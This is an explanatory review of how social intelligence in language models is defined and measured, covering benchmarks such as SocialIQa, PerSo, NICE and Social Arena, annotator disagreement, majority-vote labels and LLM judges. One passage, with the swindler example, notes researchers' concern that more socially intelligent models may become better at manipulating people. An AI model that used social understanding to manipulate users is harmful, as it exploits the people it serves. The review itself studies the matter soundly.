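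SocialIQa has a further problem with its answers. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) had people rate how plausible each answer was, and identified questions that may be faulty. One question it classes as ambiguous begins with Robin seeing what a mess Aubrey is and changing her into clean clothes. A model can lose marks for a sensible answer to such a question, so even one that understood people perfectly might not get a perfect score.

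### Why the behavioural scores are different

For the other six datasets, which test behaviour, the scores measure how often people preferred a model's reply to the original human one. They preferred GPT-4's reply in 78.5 to 97.8 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, and in 93.5 per cent of counselling cases.

GPT-4's scores for counselling and recognising sarcasm can't show which it was better at, because they measure different things. The sarcasm score measures agreement with a correct answer, whereas the counselling score measures how often one reply beat another. The average human scores 50 per cent on the counselling test by definition, however good people are at the task, and there is no figure for the best human. If nine out of ten human replies came from people who dashed off a sentence and the tenth from an excellent counsellor, a model that always wrote a decent paragraph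 could win 90 per cent of the comparisons and still be much worse than the counsellor.

The people choosing between replies were also not the people who needed help. Li and colleagues report that these choosers liked detailed counselling replies with specific, actionable advice, and marked down some machine replies in everyday conversation as artificially friendly. These preferences are reasonable, but an observer can't tell whether a distressed person would have felt understood or followed the advice.

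Models did worse when they had to take part in a conversation or stay in character. People preferred Claude's written arguments 93.6 per cent of the time, but its persuasive replies in dialogue only 74.3 per cent of the time. In casual chat, the preference rate for its replies fell from 74.7 to 64.0 per cent when it had to keep to a given persona.

### Where newer models stand

Simple intent recognition is no longer much of a challenge. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) treat it as a standard task in *Beyond Confidence* and use benchmarks such as ToMBench, a test of theory of mind, for harder tasks.

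Indirect language remained difficult for longer. *SI-Bench* (2025) tested models such as Claude Opus 4 on conversations between people, divided into 12 kinds of complex situation. Models scored lowest on euphemism, ambiguity, vagueness, and irony or sarcasm, and did better when people stated their intentions openly. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, concludes that making models larger does not guarantee that they understand sarcasm, especially when it depends on culture or context.

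*PerSo* provides more recent figures, using 200 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. People post an opinion there, others argue against it, and the poster marks any reply that changed their mind. *PerSo* tests behavioural intelligence by giving models a post with two replies and asking which one changed the poster's mind. It tests cognitive intelligence by asking them to predict, from four options, what the poster would believe, feel or intend after reading a reply.

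| Percentage correct | Belief | Emotion | Intent | Picking the successful reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0 | 59.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, without written reasoning | 80.5 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| Average of three people | 70.0 | 60.0 | 72.5 | 60.0 |
| Best of three people | 85.0 | 65.0 | 85.0 | 75.0 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

The three people answered only 40 questions of each cognitive kind, so one question is worth 2.5 points, more than the gap between Sonnet and the best person on belief. They judged 20 pairs of replies, so one pair is worth 5 points. Models and people therefore look roughly level, except on emotion, where most models were far behind. Part of that gap may come from the answer key. A model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, derived the correct emotion from the poster's next message. When the three people later saw that message, their choices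 of emotion agreed at a kappa of only 0.62, compared with 0.91 for belief.

The 20 models tested in *ZenGen* averaged 66 per cent on mental states, 68 per cent on norms and 69 per cent on social interaction. Norms therefore don't stand out as a weakness, despite the shortage of datasets. But the researchers had selected hard questions in each area, so similar scores don't necessarily mean that models are equally good at all three.

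Moral conflicts look harder for models. In *SocialReasonBench* (2026), which asks questions about videos, GPT-4o correctly answered 85 per cent of questions about recognising intent but only 29 per cent of those about moral dilemmas. People scored roughly 85 to 93 per cent on every kind of question. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar pattern. Other models have since overtaken those tested in all of these studies, so the best current scores are probably higher.

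### Whether the three parts cover everything

Li and colleagues make two claims about the literature, and their citations support neither very well. The first is that AI lacked a definition of social intelligence that was both precise and holistic. For this they cite *The Tromsø Social Intelligence Scale, a self-report measure of social intelligence* (2001), which presents a 21-item questionnaire for people. In it, Silvera and colleagues do complain of "definitional problems", but in psychology. The claim about AI may well have been true in 2024, but a paper from 2001 can't establish it.

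Li and colleagues' second claim is that the three parts cover social intelligence comprehensively, and they cite two studies to support it. One is Barnes and Sternberg's 1989 study of how people judge photographs of couples and supervisors, which did not test norms, culture or conversation. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues describe the study much more fairly, as an example of a definition that covers only the cognitive side.

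The other study is more relevant. In *The implicit use of explicit conceptions of social intelligence*, Kosmitzki and John (1993) had people judge how central 18 possible components were to social intelligence. The most central included understanding others, knowing social rules, and dealing with people. These correspond quite well to the cognitive, situational and behavioural parts, which gives some support to including all three in the definition.

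It gives less support to the way Li and colleagues arrange them. When participants described somebody they knew, the central components formed a single factor instead of three. Social influence, which Li and colleagues treat as part of behavioural intelligence, formed a separate factor that included leadership, dominance and manipulating others. Social memory, which their taxonomy omits, formed another. If a chatbot forgot in March what a user had said about a bereavement in February, that would be a social failing, but none of the ten subcategories covers it.

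The single factor may partly be a product of the study's method, because Kosmitzki and John asked participants to describe a peer they liked or disliked, and people tend to see good qualities of every kind in their friends. The 18 components are also not an authoritative checklist for finding gaps. Kang and colleagues point out that psychologists drew up this and similar lists without an explicit theory.

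Li and colleagues cite Hunt's 1928 paper as an example of a purely behavioural definition, as a source for the cognitive part, and as an example of a situational test. Each citation has some basis, since Hunt's definition was about getting along with others and the test asked about mental states and social situations. But if one written test can represent all three parts, it is poor evidence that the parts are separate.

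### Whether the parts are separate

The original results can't establish convergent or discriminant validity for the three parts, because three models are too few for meaningful correlations. The little evidence they provide is discouraging, since every model's rank changes between the two datasets Li and colleagues use to test understanding of beliefs. On abortion, GPT-4 scored 76.7, Claude 59.2 and Llama 2 45.8. On mergers, Llama 2 scored 75.0, GPT-4 55.8 and Claude 47.5.

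In both datasets, the task is to label the position that somebody takes in a text. Working out that Sally will look for her ball in the basket would also count as understanding a belief, but it is a different skill, so "belief" is a less precise category than it seems.

The boundaries between the three kinds are uncertain. Li and colleagues classify SocialIQa as a test of situational intelligence because its questions describe social events. But answering the question about Aubrey's babysitting requires predicting what Tracy will want to do next, which is an intent, so by their own definition the question tests cognitive intelligence at least as much.

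*PerSo* allows a better check because its scores cover 15 combinations of model and setting. Scores for belief, emotion and intent correlate with one another at 0.85 to 0.92, but they correlate with picking the successful reply at only 0.54 to 0.60. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best cognitive scores of the three DeepSeek models and the worst behavioural score. This is what one would expect if understanding people and choosing what to say to them were partly separate abilities.

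Campbell and Fiske would object that the three cognitive tests share a format. All three use four-option questions that the same model wrote about the same messages, while in the behavioural test models rate two replies. Chance also affects the behavioural scores more, since they are based on 200 comparisons and all lie between 60.5 and 76 per cent. This noise lowers correlations.

The check also cannot include situational intelligence, because *PerSo* adopts Li and colleagues' cognitive and behavioural definitions but not their situational one. The omission is understandable, since knowledge of the situation affects the result in a real message mainly by improving the system's interpretation or reply. Researchers can still test that knowledge directly, as NormBank does by checking whether behaviour suits a setting. Situational knowledge is therefore something like Cantor and Kihlstrom's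 social knowledge, which a system may have but fail to use.

Li and colleagues do not test all the subcategories they define. Their 18 datasets include none for information sharing, one of the three behavioural skills, and none specifically for speaker information, although that is the most common subject of situational datasets. They test culture only in combination with intent. Their model results therefore cover only some of the abilities in their definition of social intelligence.

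The swindler also meets all three parts of this definition, because he understands the lonely widower, knows what a visitor is expected to do, and achieves his social goal. A situationally intelligent person is aware of moral norms, among other things, but may not follow them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models may become better at manipulation as they become more socially intelligent, and say that such risks are beyond the scope of their work.

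Later researchers have borrowed from this definition but have not treated it as final. *SocialArena* (2026) described its own as "the first systematic and comprehensive definition" of social intelligence for language models.

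## Six competencies, and why social concepts resist exact labels

Most of the tasks Li and colleagues gave to models had an answer key. In a 2024 position paper, Mathur and colleagues question whether such keys can exist for many social concepts. They start from six abilities, taking five from Weis and Süß's model and adding social interaction.

| Competency | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
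| Social perception | Picking up social information through the senses | Noticing that a manager paused before calling a talk "interesting" |
| Social knowledge | Knowing social facts and norms | Knowing that managers often soften criticism |
| Social memory | Storing and recalling knowledge about oneself and others | Remembering that this manager said "interesting" in March and then asked for a rewrite |
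| Social reasoning | Drawing conclusions from what one perceives and from common sense | Concluding that the manager may have reservations |
| Social creativity | Imagining how a social situation could have been different | Working out what the manager would have said about a talk they loved |
| Social interaction | Taking part in exchanges in which each side adjusts to the other | Raising the doubt with the speaker, and changing approach if the speaker becomes defensive |

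Adding interaction restores the behavioural half of Thorndike's definition, which Weis and Süß had left out. It doesn't restore his requirement to act wisely, because two people can adjust to each other's every remark without acting wisely, as in an escalating quarrel.

### Three meanings of social creativity

Mathur and colleagues write that social creativity is sometimes called theory of mind, but this doesn't fit the model they started from, which is Weis and Süß's. Weis and Süß trace creative social intelligence to Guilford's tests, in which people think up many answers, whereas a false-belief test has one correct answer, such as where Sally will look for her ball. In Weis and Süß's model, a false-belief test fits better under social understanding, which Mathur and colleagues call social reasoning.

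Both abilities draw on imagination. To predict where Sally will look, one has to imagine the room as she believes it to be, and imagining alternatives helps one list what a scene could mean. But a person could be good at one ability and poor at the other. Someone may usually find the most likely explanation for a remark without thinking of any others, or may think of ten without knowing which is most likely.

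*The Social Gaze of LLMs*, the 2025 review of 176 publications, uses the same six names but defines creativity in yet another way, as producing output that is new in its context and socially effective. It found social perception in all the systems, knowledge in 98 per cent, reasoning in 95, memory in 69, interaction in 42 and creativity in 18.

The figure for perception is a result of the reviewers' decision to exclude text-only systems. The figure for creativity depends on how the term is defined. The reviewers counted inferring hidden intentions as reasoning. If they had counted theory of mind as creativity, as Mathur and colleagues do, many more systems would have qualified. The reviewers complain that social intelligence in AI remains "fragmented and inconsistently defined", and their own use of "creativity" adds to the inconsistency.

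### Concepts that depend on interpretation

Mathur and colleagues' more fundamental argument draws on the philosopher John Searle. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has physical properties whatever anybody thinks, but whether that person is a friend or a stranger depends on how people regard one another.
2. Rapport, tension and conflict depend on people's interpretations in the same way.
3. People interpret the same exchange differently, and their interpretations change while it goes on.

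Conclusion: no single category or number can represent such a concept for a whole interaction.

The first two steps establish less than they seem to. Searle himself held that money exists only because people believe in it, yet it is an objective fact that a particular note is a ten-dollar bill. Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, adds that racism and recessions can exist even if nobody has the concept. Agreement doesn't always settle the matter either. If everyone at a riotous cocktail party insists that it was only a party, a judge may still be right to call it a brawl.

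Similarly, two colleagues can be tense with each other before either notices, and an observer who spots the tension is right. Barnes and Sternberg's photographs also had correct answers, because the people in them either were a couple or weren't. Rapport is harder to label mainly because researchers haven't agreed on what it is or how much of it counts as "some". This objection is narrower than Mathur and colleagues' own, but it still makes an answer key hard to write.

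### Putting a number on rapport

Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990) proposed in *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* that rapport consists of mutual attentiveness, positivity and coordination. Each of these is open to interpretation. A listener who keeps looking at the speaker may be thinking about something else. Friendly teasing can sound hostile to an outsider. People who are quarrelling often watch each other closely and reply promptly, so attentiveness and coordination can be high when rapport is low.

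Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal also proposed that the weight of each component changes as a relationship develops. Suppose an observer gives two people who tease each other 8 out of 10 for attentiveness, 2 for positivity and 8 for coordination. If the weights for strangers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, their rapport is (0.3 × 8) + (0.5 × 2) + (0.2 × 8) = 5.0. If the weights for old friends are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, it is 6.8. An observer who doesn't know whether the two are strangers or old friends can't tell which figure to use.

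Researchers still need a numerical score to train a model. In *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* (2026), a study of people interacting with robots, three trained observers watched videos and rated the rapport each person appeared to have with the robot. They scored eight items from 1 to 5, four on connection and four on coordination, and the rapport score was the average.

Such a score describes how people appear to others, which may differ from how they see themselves. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared participants' own reports of their emotions in customer-service conversations with labels from three outside annotators. Agreement averaged only 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The annotators often marked gratitude that participants had not reported, possibly because they relied on phrases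 such as "thank you".

The gap may be smaller when the content matters personally to the speaker. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested how well models trained on observers' labels predicted speakers' own reports. Agreement on how positive or negative the speakers felt was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for personally important content. Agreement on how energised they felt was about zero.

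People's own reports are not a perfect standard either. In a pilot for *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, one annotator tried to predict answers they had given as a participant weeks earlier. They got 80.5 per cent of the yes-or-no answers right, not much better than their average of 73.4 per cent on other people's conversations. This was one person and one conversation, but it suggests that some disagreement between participants and observers comes from noise in the participants' answers.

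### What a majority vote hides

According to Mathur and colleagues, researchers have mostly combined annotators' judgements into a single label, often by majority vote. Suppose five annotators watch recordings of two meetings and say whether there was tension. All five see tension in the budget meeting, but only three see it in the planning meeting. A majority vote gives both meetings the label "tension". A model that answers "no tension" for both gets both wrong, although two of the five annotators gave the same answer for the planning meeting.

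The planning meeting's label also depends heavily on who was on the panel. If 60 per cent of all possible annotators would see tension there, a new panel of five would reverse the label about 32 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent would see tension in the budget meeting, a new panel of five would reverse that label less than once in 800 times.

Majority voting can also make a model look better than people. In a benchmark with equal numbers of 5–0 and 3–2 votes, annotators would match the answer key 80 per cent of the time on average. A model that always predicted the majority would score 100 per cent, even if it could not explain why two people saw the planning meeting differently.

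In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-5's predictions accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in people's average judgements of everyday norms. Several models came closer to the average than the vast majority of individuals did. The researchers caution that this does not necessarily imply human-like social intelligence.

Some benchmarks, such as *NICE*, rely on expert rankings instead, but a different panel can produce different labels. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared online workers with experts on 21 aspects of empathic communication. The median kappa for agreement between the two groups was 0.33, and the workers gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 aspects. A chatbot would therefore tend to seem more empathic if workers rated it. The experts know the theory better,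 but the workers may be more like the chatbot's users.

### How much people disagree

In *Surfacing the Unsaid*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of Chinese texts whose writers may imply more than they write. Three experts independently relabelled 300 of the texts. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.52 on how the wording related to the implied feeling, 0.34 on the writer's intent, and 0.31 on the exact emotion, chosen from 25. The most common dispute about implied feeling, making up 20.9 per cent of the disagreements, was whether neutral wording concealed a positive feeling or a negative one, as with the manager's "interesting".

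The experts' average agreement on intent rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.79 when their labels for the implied feeling were consistent. Many disputes about intent therefore seem to begin with disagreement about feeling, although the texts they agreed on may also have been easier in general.

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) studied disagreement between and within countries. They collected 4,098 judgements from 200 people about 63 constructed situations in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference. In one situation, set in India, the custom is to wait for the host to begin a meal, and the preference is to start while the food is hot. Participants said what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate. The table gives the percentage of answers that favoured the preference over the custom.

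| Participants' country | What they would do | What they thought was appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1 | 30.0 |
| India | 23.9 | 18.6 |
| South Africa | 33.9 | 41.1 |
| United Kingdom | 23.9 | 21.8 |
| United States | 22.9 | 26.8 |

An answer key that always favoured the custom would match most answers in every country, but it would mark 19 to 42 per cent of answers wrong. The wording of the question also affected the answers. Brazilians were more willing to break a custom than to call breaking it appropriate, while the reverse was true of South Africans.

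Participants agreed with one another least when they judged situations in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that familiarity makes norms seem more negotiable. If so, recruiting local annotators, an obvious remedy for cultural bias, would make a benchmark's labels better informed but increase disagreement among annotators.

Variation in the models' answers across situations correlated at best weakly with how much people disagreed. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. All six models compared were small, so larger ones may do better.

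People agree about some social judgements. *VideoNorms* (2025) had annotators decide whether characters in television dramas followed or broke a norm. For workplace dramas, agreement measured by a version of kappa reached 0.89 for an American series and 0.95 for a Chinese one. But these figures cover only cases where the annotators had already agreed on which norm applied, and people often disagree about that.

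### Ways to handle disagreement, and what they cost

Researchers can keep all the votes and have models predict how people will split. For the planning meeting, the correct answer would then be 60 per cent for tension and 40 per cent against. The main drawback is that this requires many more annotators, because five votes give a very rough estimate. To be reasonably sure of getting within 10 percentage points of a true 60 per cent, a researcher would need about 90 people per question.

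Some of the spread in annotators' answers is also error. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25 per cent of the time. If this means that people change a quarter of their yes-or-no answers when they see a question again, and their slips are independent, each answer has about a 15 per cent chance of being a slip. Five people who really agree would then vote unanimously only 45 per cent of the time. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical method for separating the effects of question difficulty from those of lasting differences between annotators, but tests it on a task that does not involve social judgement.

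Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) explain in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* that even exact percentages don't show how annotators disagree. Suppose three annotators label a passage. If two choose fear and the third chooses anticipation, fear gets two thirds of the possible votes and anticipation one third. The result is the same if one annotator chooses both emotions, another chooses only fear, and the third chooses neither. But in the first case the annotators disagree about which emotion is present, while in the second one of them thinks both are. Knowing that people split 60 to 40 also doesn't determine which single reply a chatbot should give.

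Mathur and colleagues suggest replacing a fixed list of labels with written descriptions of social situations that can change during training and use. A description of the planning meeting might be, "They joke throughout, but the younger one goes quiet whenever the deadline comes up." This gives a reader more information than "tension" and is compatible with both views of the meeting.

Annotators' written reasons can also separate real disagreement from mistakes. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), Arabic speakers rated models' replies from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness, and the researchers examined the 50 most disputed. One reply to a request for a post about the harms of the hijab got 5, 5 and 1 because annotators differed over how to treat a refusal. Another reply, to a question about when a daughter may live with her boyfriend, got 1, 1 and 5. The researchers classed that case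 as an annotator's error because a rating did not match the reason given for it, which the ratings alone would not have shown.

Answers written in words are harder to score than exact labels. Mathur, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Social Genome*, collected 1,486 written chains of reasoning about 272 videos, and used measures of meaning and structure to evaluate the chains that models wrote. But two good descriptions of a meeting may have little in common, so someone has to decide whether a different description is wrong. Using an LLM as the judge doesn't solve this, because researchers have to check its judgments against those of people, who may disagree with each other. Words may also fail to capture some signals, such as the exact length of a pause. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* found that most systems turn video and sound into text or still images before the language model receives them,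 which can remove timing and tone of voice.

The easiest approach is to test models only where people agree. For *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark about whether norms are universal or specific to a culture, three annotators checked each proposed label, and the researchers kept a norm if at least two accepted its label. Of the 3,323 remaining norms, 97.4 per cent had unanimous votes. The researchers note that this figure describes the norms they kept, not how hard the task is in general. When people labelled norms from scratch, their agreement (kappa) was 0.78.

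Selecting questions this way can make a subject look more settled than it is. Öhman and colleagues had three people label emotions in 1,677 short passages from *The Old Man and the Sea*, but one of them labelled only 184. Agreement between the other two was 0.49 on those 184 passages and 0.38 on the whole book, so the selected passages were easier to agree on.

This drawback may be acceptable when the goal is to catch serious failures, since a chatbot that misses what every annotator sees has an obvious fault. But such a benchmark would probably leave out the manager's "interesting", because people can reasonably disagree about whether it was a criticism.

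## Two benchmarks of 2026 that each claim a comprehensive definition

In 2026 two research teams each tried to replace these partial definitions with a complete one, and both call their work "systematic and comprehensive". Qi and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and Huawei, built NICE by asking experts what social intelligence consists of and writing questions for each part. Wang and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba, built Social Arena by having models play characters and paying people to say which model played them better.

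### How experts drew up NICE

The name stands for norm, interaction, cognition and experience. Qi and colleagues arrived at these categories in four steps:

1. They read eight classical theories of human social intelligence, including Thorndike's and Guilford's, along with recent reviews of work on AI, and interviewed ten experts.
2. Sixteen experts rated every proposed component for how necessary, relevant and distinct it was.
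3. Five experts discussed the components that still caused disagreement and voted anonymously on eight disputed points.
4. Nine experts compared the components two at a time to decide how much each should count.

The last step includes a check that each expert's judgments are consistent. An expert who says that understanding is twice as important as communication, and communication three times as important as morality, should also say that understanding is six times as important as morality. Two of the nine experts contradicted themselves too much, so the final weights come from the other seven.

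The four categories follow the course of an exchange. A system takes in social information (cognition), responds (interaction) and learns from what happens next (experience), while norms guide the whole process. Qi and colleagues divide the categories into 11 dimensions, and the dimensions into 34 narrower skills they call facets.

| Category | Dimension | Weight | Questions | Models, % correct | People, % correct |
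|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Social perception | 14% | 12 | 78.9 | 66.7 |
| Cognition | Understanding and insight | 22% | 12 | 80.6 | 81.5 |
| Interaction | Communication | 16% | 12 | 42.8 | 51.8 |
| Interaction | Using emotional information | 11% | 12 | 95.6 | 82.7 |
| Interaction | Managing relationships | 5% | 13 | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Interaction | Self-consistency | 5% | 12 | 72.2 | 58.3 |
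| Experience | Learning by imitation | 8% | 12 | 63.9 | 60.7 |
| Experience | Adaptive learning | 8% | 12 | 78.9 | 68.5 |
| Norm | Sociocultural intelligence | 4% | 12 | 67.2 | 71.4 |
| Norm | Social responsibility | 4% | 12 | 90.0 | 72.6 |
| Norm | Moral and ethical intelligence | 3% | 16 | 71.7 | 73.2 |
| All | | 100% | 137 | 75.1 | 70.4 |

The three norm dimensions, which are what remains of Thorndike's "act wisely", carry only 11 per cent of the weight. A system could therefore get every norm question wrong and still have a weighted score of 89 per cent, so one that behaved like the swindler who befriended a widower to get at his savings could score well.

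The experts' approval is evidence that the list looks sensible to people trained in the field, but it doesn't establish that the 11 dimensions are separate abilities. Guilford's six factors for understanding behaviour also followed from a careful theory, and a later analysis of the same tests found only one factor. Qi and colleagues would have needed far more test-takers than their 5 models and 14 people to check the 11 dimensions with factor analysis.

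### Five models and 14 people

Each NICE question describes a situation and gives three possible responses to rank from best to worst. For the user whose manager called a talk "interesting", the responses might be to suggest asking the manager what to change, to wish the user luck, and to announce that the manager hated the talk. An answer gets credit only if the whole order is correct, so random guessing scores about 17 per cent.

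Two researchers with a background in psychology wrote the 137 questions in Chinese, adapting 88 of them from existing tests and benchmarks. Twelve other people then rated the questions for clarity, relevance to the intended skill and neutrality. The 14 test takers were native Chinese speakers with at least an undergraduate education.

The models averaged 75.1 per cent and the people 70.4 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored almost 79, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 75, Qwen3.6-Plus 73 and Claude Opus 4.7 71. Newer models have since overtaken all five.

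Both the people and the models scored lowest on communication, at 51.8 and 42.8 per cent respectively. Qi and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a question about meeting somebody for the first time. Every person and every model chose the same best response. Another option was to bow at 180 degrees, which would mean folding oneself in half. Ten of the 14 people ranked this last, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ranked it second every time. When asked to explain, GPT-5.5 interpreted the bow as a sign of politeness, whereas one human participant called it implausible.

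This is a real mistake, and a test that scored only the choice of best response would have missed it. But either model would still have given good advice to a user who asked how to greet a stranger. A model that always picked the best response and ranked the other two at random would score 50 per cent on NICE, so the models' 42.8 per cent in communication may partly reflect trouble ranking bad responses.

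### How firm the NICE results are

Qi and colleagues conclude that people reliably beat models at communication, based on a comparison of 14 people with what they list in a table as 15 models. These are five models, each tested three times with settings that make their answers as predictable as possible. In communication, 47 of the 60 combinations of model and question gave the same result, right or wrong, in all three runs, so the three runs add little more information than one.

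With 15 models, the 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 17 percentage points. If we average each model's runs so that each model counts once, the interval runs from slightly below zero to about 18 points, so chance could explain the gap. After the same correction, the interval for the models' overall lead of 4.7 points runs from about 0.4 to 9 points, which barely excludes zero.

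The gap in communication also amounts to only about one question out of 12. Those questions cover six facets, an average of two each, and the results for nonverbal communication are consistent with that facet having just one question, the one about the bow. Qi and colleagues treat people's 24.8-point lead on this facet as exploratory because there were so few questions. They are less cautious about people's 52.4-point lead in multi-turn communication, where Claude Opus 4.7 got everything right and Qwen3.6-Plus got everything wrong.

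The paper also reports that the two strongest models overall were the weakest at communication, and that the weakest overall was the strongest at it. It suggests that communication may be a fairly independent skill that does not reliably improve as models get better overall. But the best and worst models at communication were less than two questions apart, so a slightly different set of questions could have changed the order.

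Another problem is that "correct" means agreeing with experts. The 14 people communicate in Chinese every day, but on the communication questions their rankings matched the experts' only about half the time. Ordinary people may rank responses badly, or the right answers may be less settled than the answer key implies. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since the evaluators gave the communication questions the lowest average ratings of any dimension for both clarity and neutrality. Where models beat people, as in social responsibility, the models may just be better at predicting what a psychologist would say.

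Qi and colleagues say that NICE is better for finding particular weaknesses than for predicting how a model will handle a real exchange. They also warn that norms from Chinese settings may not hold elsewhere.

### How Social Arena works

Wang and colleagues define social intelligence as the ability to infer one's own and others' mental states and to behave in ways that fit the situation, while staying consistent in a role. They divide mental states into intentions, emotions, desires, perceptions, knowledge, beliefs and non-literal communication, such as sarcasm and polite evasion.

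The scenario templates combine six features to cover many kinds of situation. A user takes part or doesn't, the interaction is between two people or within a group, and it is formal or informal. Each template also has one of five kinds of relationship, one of three patterns of interest (one side gains what the other loses, both can gain, or both can lose), and one of five motives, from hunger to self-fulfilment. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 600 templates. A language model turned them into 5,702 scenarios, using keywords from old books to make the scenarios less repetitive.

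In one scenario, two former colleagues meet in a café. Alex's company has just raised money, while Jamie's department is losing staff. Jamie mentions working three weekends in a row and answering emails at 2 a.m. The model has to reply as Alex. It first writes down its inferences about what both characters feel, want or know, then replies in one to three sentences.

People see replies from two unnamed models and say which is better, or that both are good or both are poor. At least three people judge each pair, and the majority decides. The 17,676 votes determine Elo ratings for 15 models. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64 per cent. GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the highest ratings, which were similar.

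The longer reply won in only 51 per cent of cases. This is a strength, because people often prefer longer answers for reasons unrelated to social skill.

The selection of scenarios is less reassuring. A user takes part in half of the templates, and for these Wang and colleagues asked for entertaining fiction, such as a palace maid who falls in love with a crown prince. From the realistic scenarios they removed suicide, serious crime, childhood abuse and the betrayal of friends, except in some cases where one character comforts another. Removing these topics was reasonable for the sake of the people who had to read the scenarios, but it leaves out many of the situations where a chatbot's social mistakes do the most harm.

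The instructions to annotators also define what counts as wise behaviour. Annotators should generally prefer the more empathetic or persuasive reply, but not one that solves the immediate problem by making the character look weak. They should not reward a character for breaking the law out of self-interest, so the swindler would lose. They should also be wary of empathy towards someone who has cheated or stolen. A prison counsellor might disagree with that last rule, and readers who see only the leaderboard won't know about it.

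### Whether models understand people better than they act

The annotators also had to explain their votes. Wang and colleagues sorted these explanations into 100 criteria and found that six of the ten most common were about behaviour, with far more complaints than praise. They conclude that models mostly detect social cues but fail to act on them.

The counts only weakly support this. Every reply contains behaviour, whereas a model lists only the few mental states it identifies as relevant, so annotators have more chances to comment on behaviour. A bad reply can also result from a subtle misunderstanding. If a model playing Alex gives career advice, it may not have inferred that Jamie wants sympathy, or it may have inferred this and still responded badly.

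Annotators often complained that models failed to see matters through or to repair a relationship. Both are hard to do in three sentences, and Social Arena scores only a single turn. Jamie never answers, so there is no way to tell whether Alex's reply helped. Wang and colleagues plan to add longer conversations later, but started with single turns because they cost less to annotate. *SI-Bench* uses 2,221 real multi-turn conversations from a social networking app.

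A better test would count how often a model still replied poorly when annotators agreed that it had understood the characters.

Social Arena provides better evidence that social skill depends on the situation. Wang and colleagues compared how models ranked in different kinds of scenario using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. To check that the rankings were not just noise, they also split the scenarios of each kind in half and compared the rankings from the two halves. Rankings were stable within friendship, family, romance, strangers and conflict, but differed between them. Workplace and business scenarios gave much the same ranking as conflict, probably because many of them involve a conflict.

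This is roughly what Cantor and Kihlstrom would have predicted, since they thought people's social knowledge was specific to each part of life.

### Whether social skill is separate from problem solving

Wang and colleagues also claim that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal" to problem solving, meaning the two are almost unrelated. Their evidence is that some models do about as well as others in science, coding and similar tests but much worse in Social Arena, such as Qwen3.5-397B compared with Qwen3-Max, and GLM-5 compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

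Such pairs would exist even if the two abilities were closely related. Suppose problem solving and social skill correlate at 0.7 across models. Models equally good at problem solving would still vary in social skill about 71 per cent as much as models in general (√(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.71). Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so it would be surprising if none looked like the two examples.

The bottom of the same leaderboard suggests that the abilities are related. The lowest places went to smaller models such as Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, which would probably also be weaker at mathematics and coding. Other benchmarks had similar results. In *PerSo*, the study of persuasion on Reddit, larger models did better within most model families. The strongest general-purpose models took most of the top places in *ZenGen*, which concludes that general reasoning helps with social questions.

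Wang and colleagues could test the claim properly by correlating all 15 ratings with the same models' problem-solving scores. The correlation would probably be well above zero, but it might still be low enough to show that social skill needs separate attention.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

LLM judges would be cheaper than human voters, but the four that Wang and colleagues tried matched the experts' verdicts only 43 to 45 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for individual people. Their reasons resembled the experts' reasons in 16 to 25 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent for people.

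Some of this gap may come from the four possible verdicts. If an expert says both replies are good and the judge slightly prefers one, the judge gets no credit. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support, cites earlier research in which people agreed with one another about 63 per cent of the time with ties and 81 per cent without them. Its three LLM judges also agreed with each other much more without ties (82 to 91 per cent) than with them (66 to 76 per cent). The judges in Social Arena might therefore do considerably better if they only had to pick the better reply.

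Annotators also often disagreed in Social Arena. All three gave the same verdict in 39 per cent of cases, only two agreed in 53 per cent, and all three differed in 8 per cent. Two annotators picked at random would therefore agree about 57 per cent of the time (39 + 53/3). That is well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but even a perfect judge would often disagree with an individual annotator.

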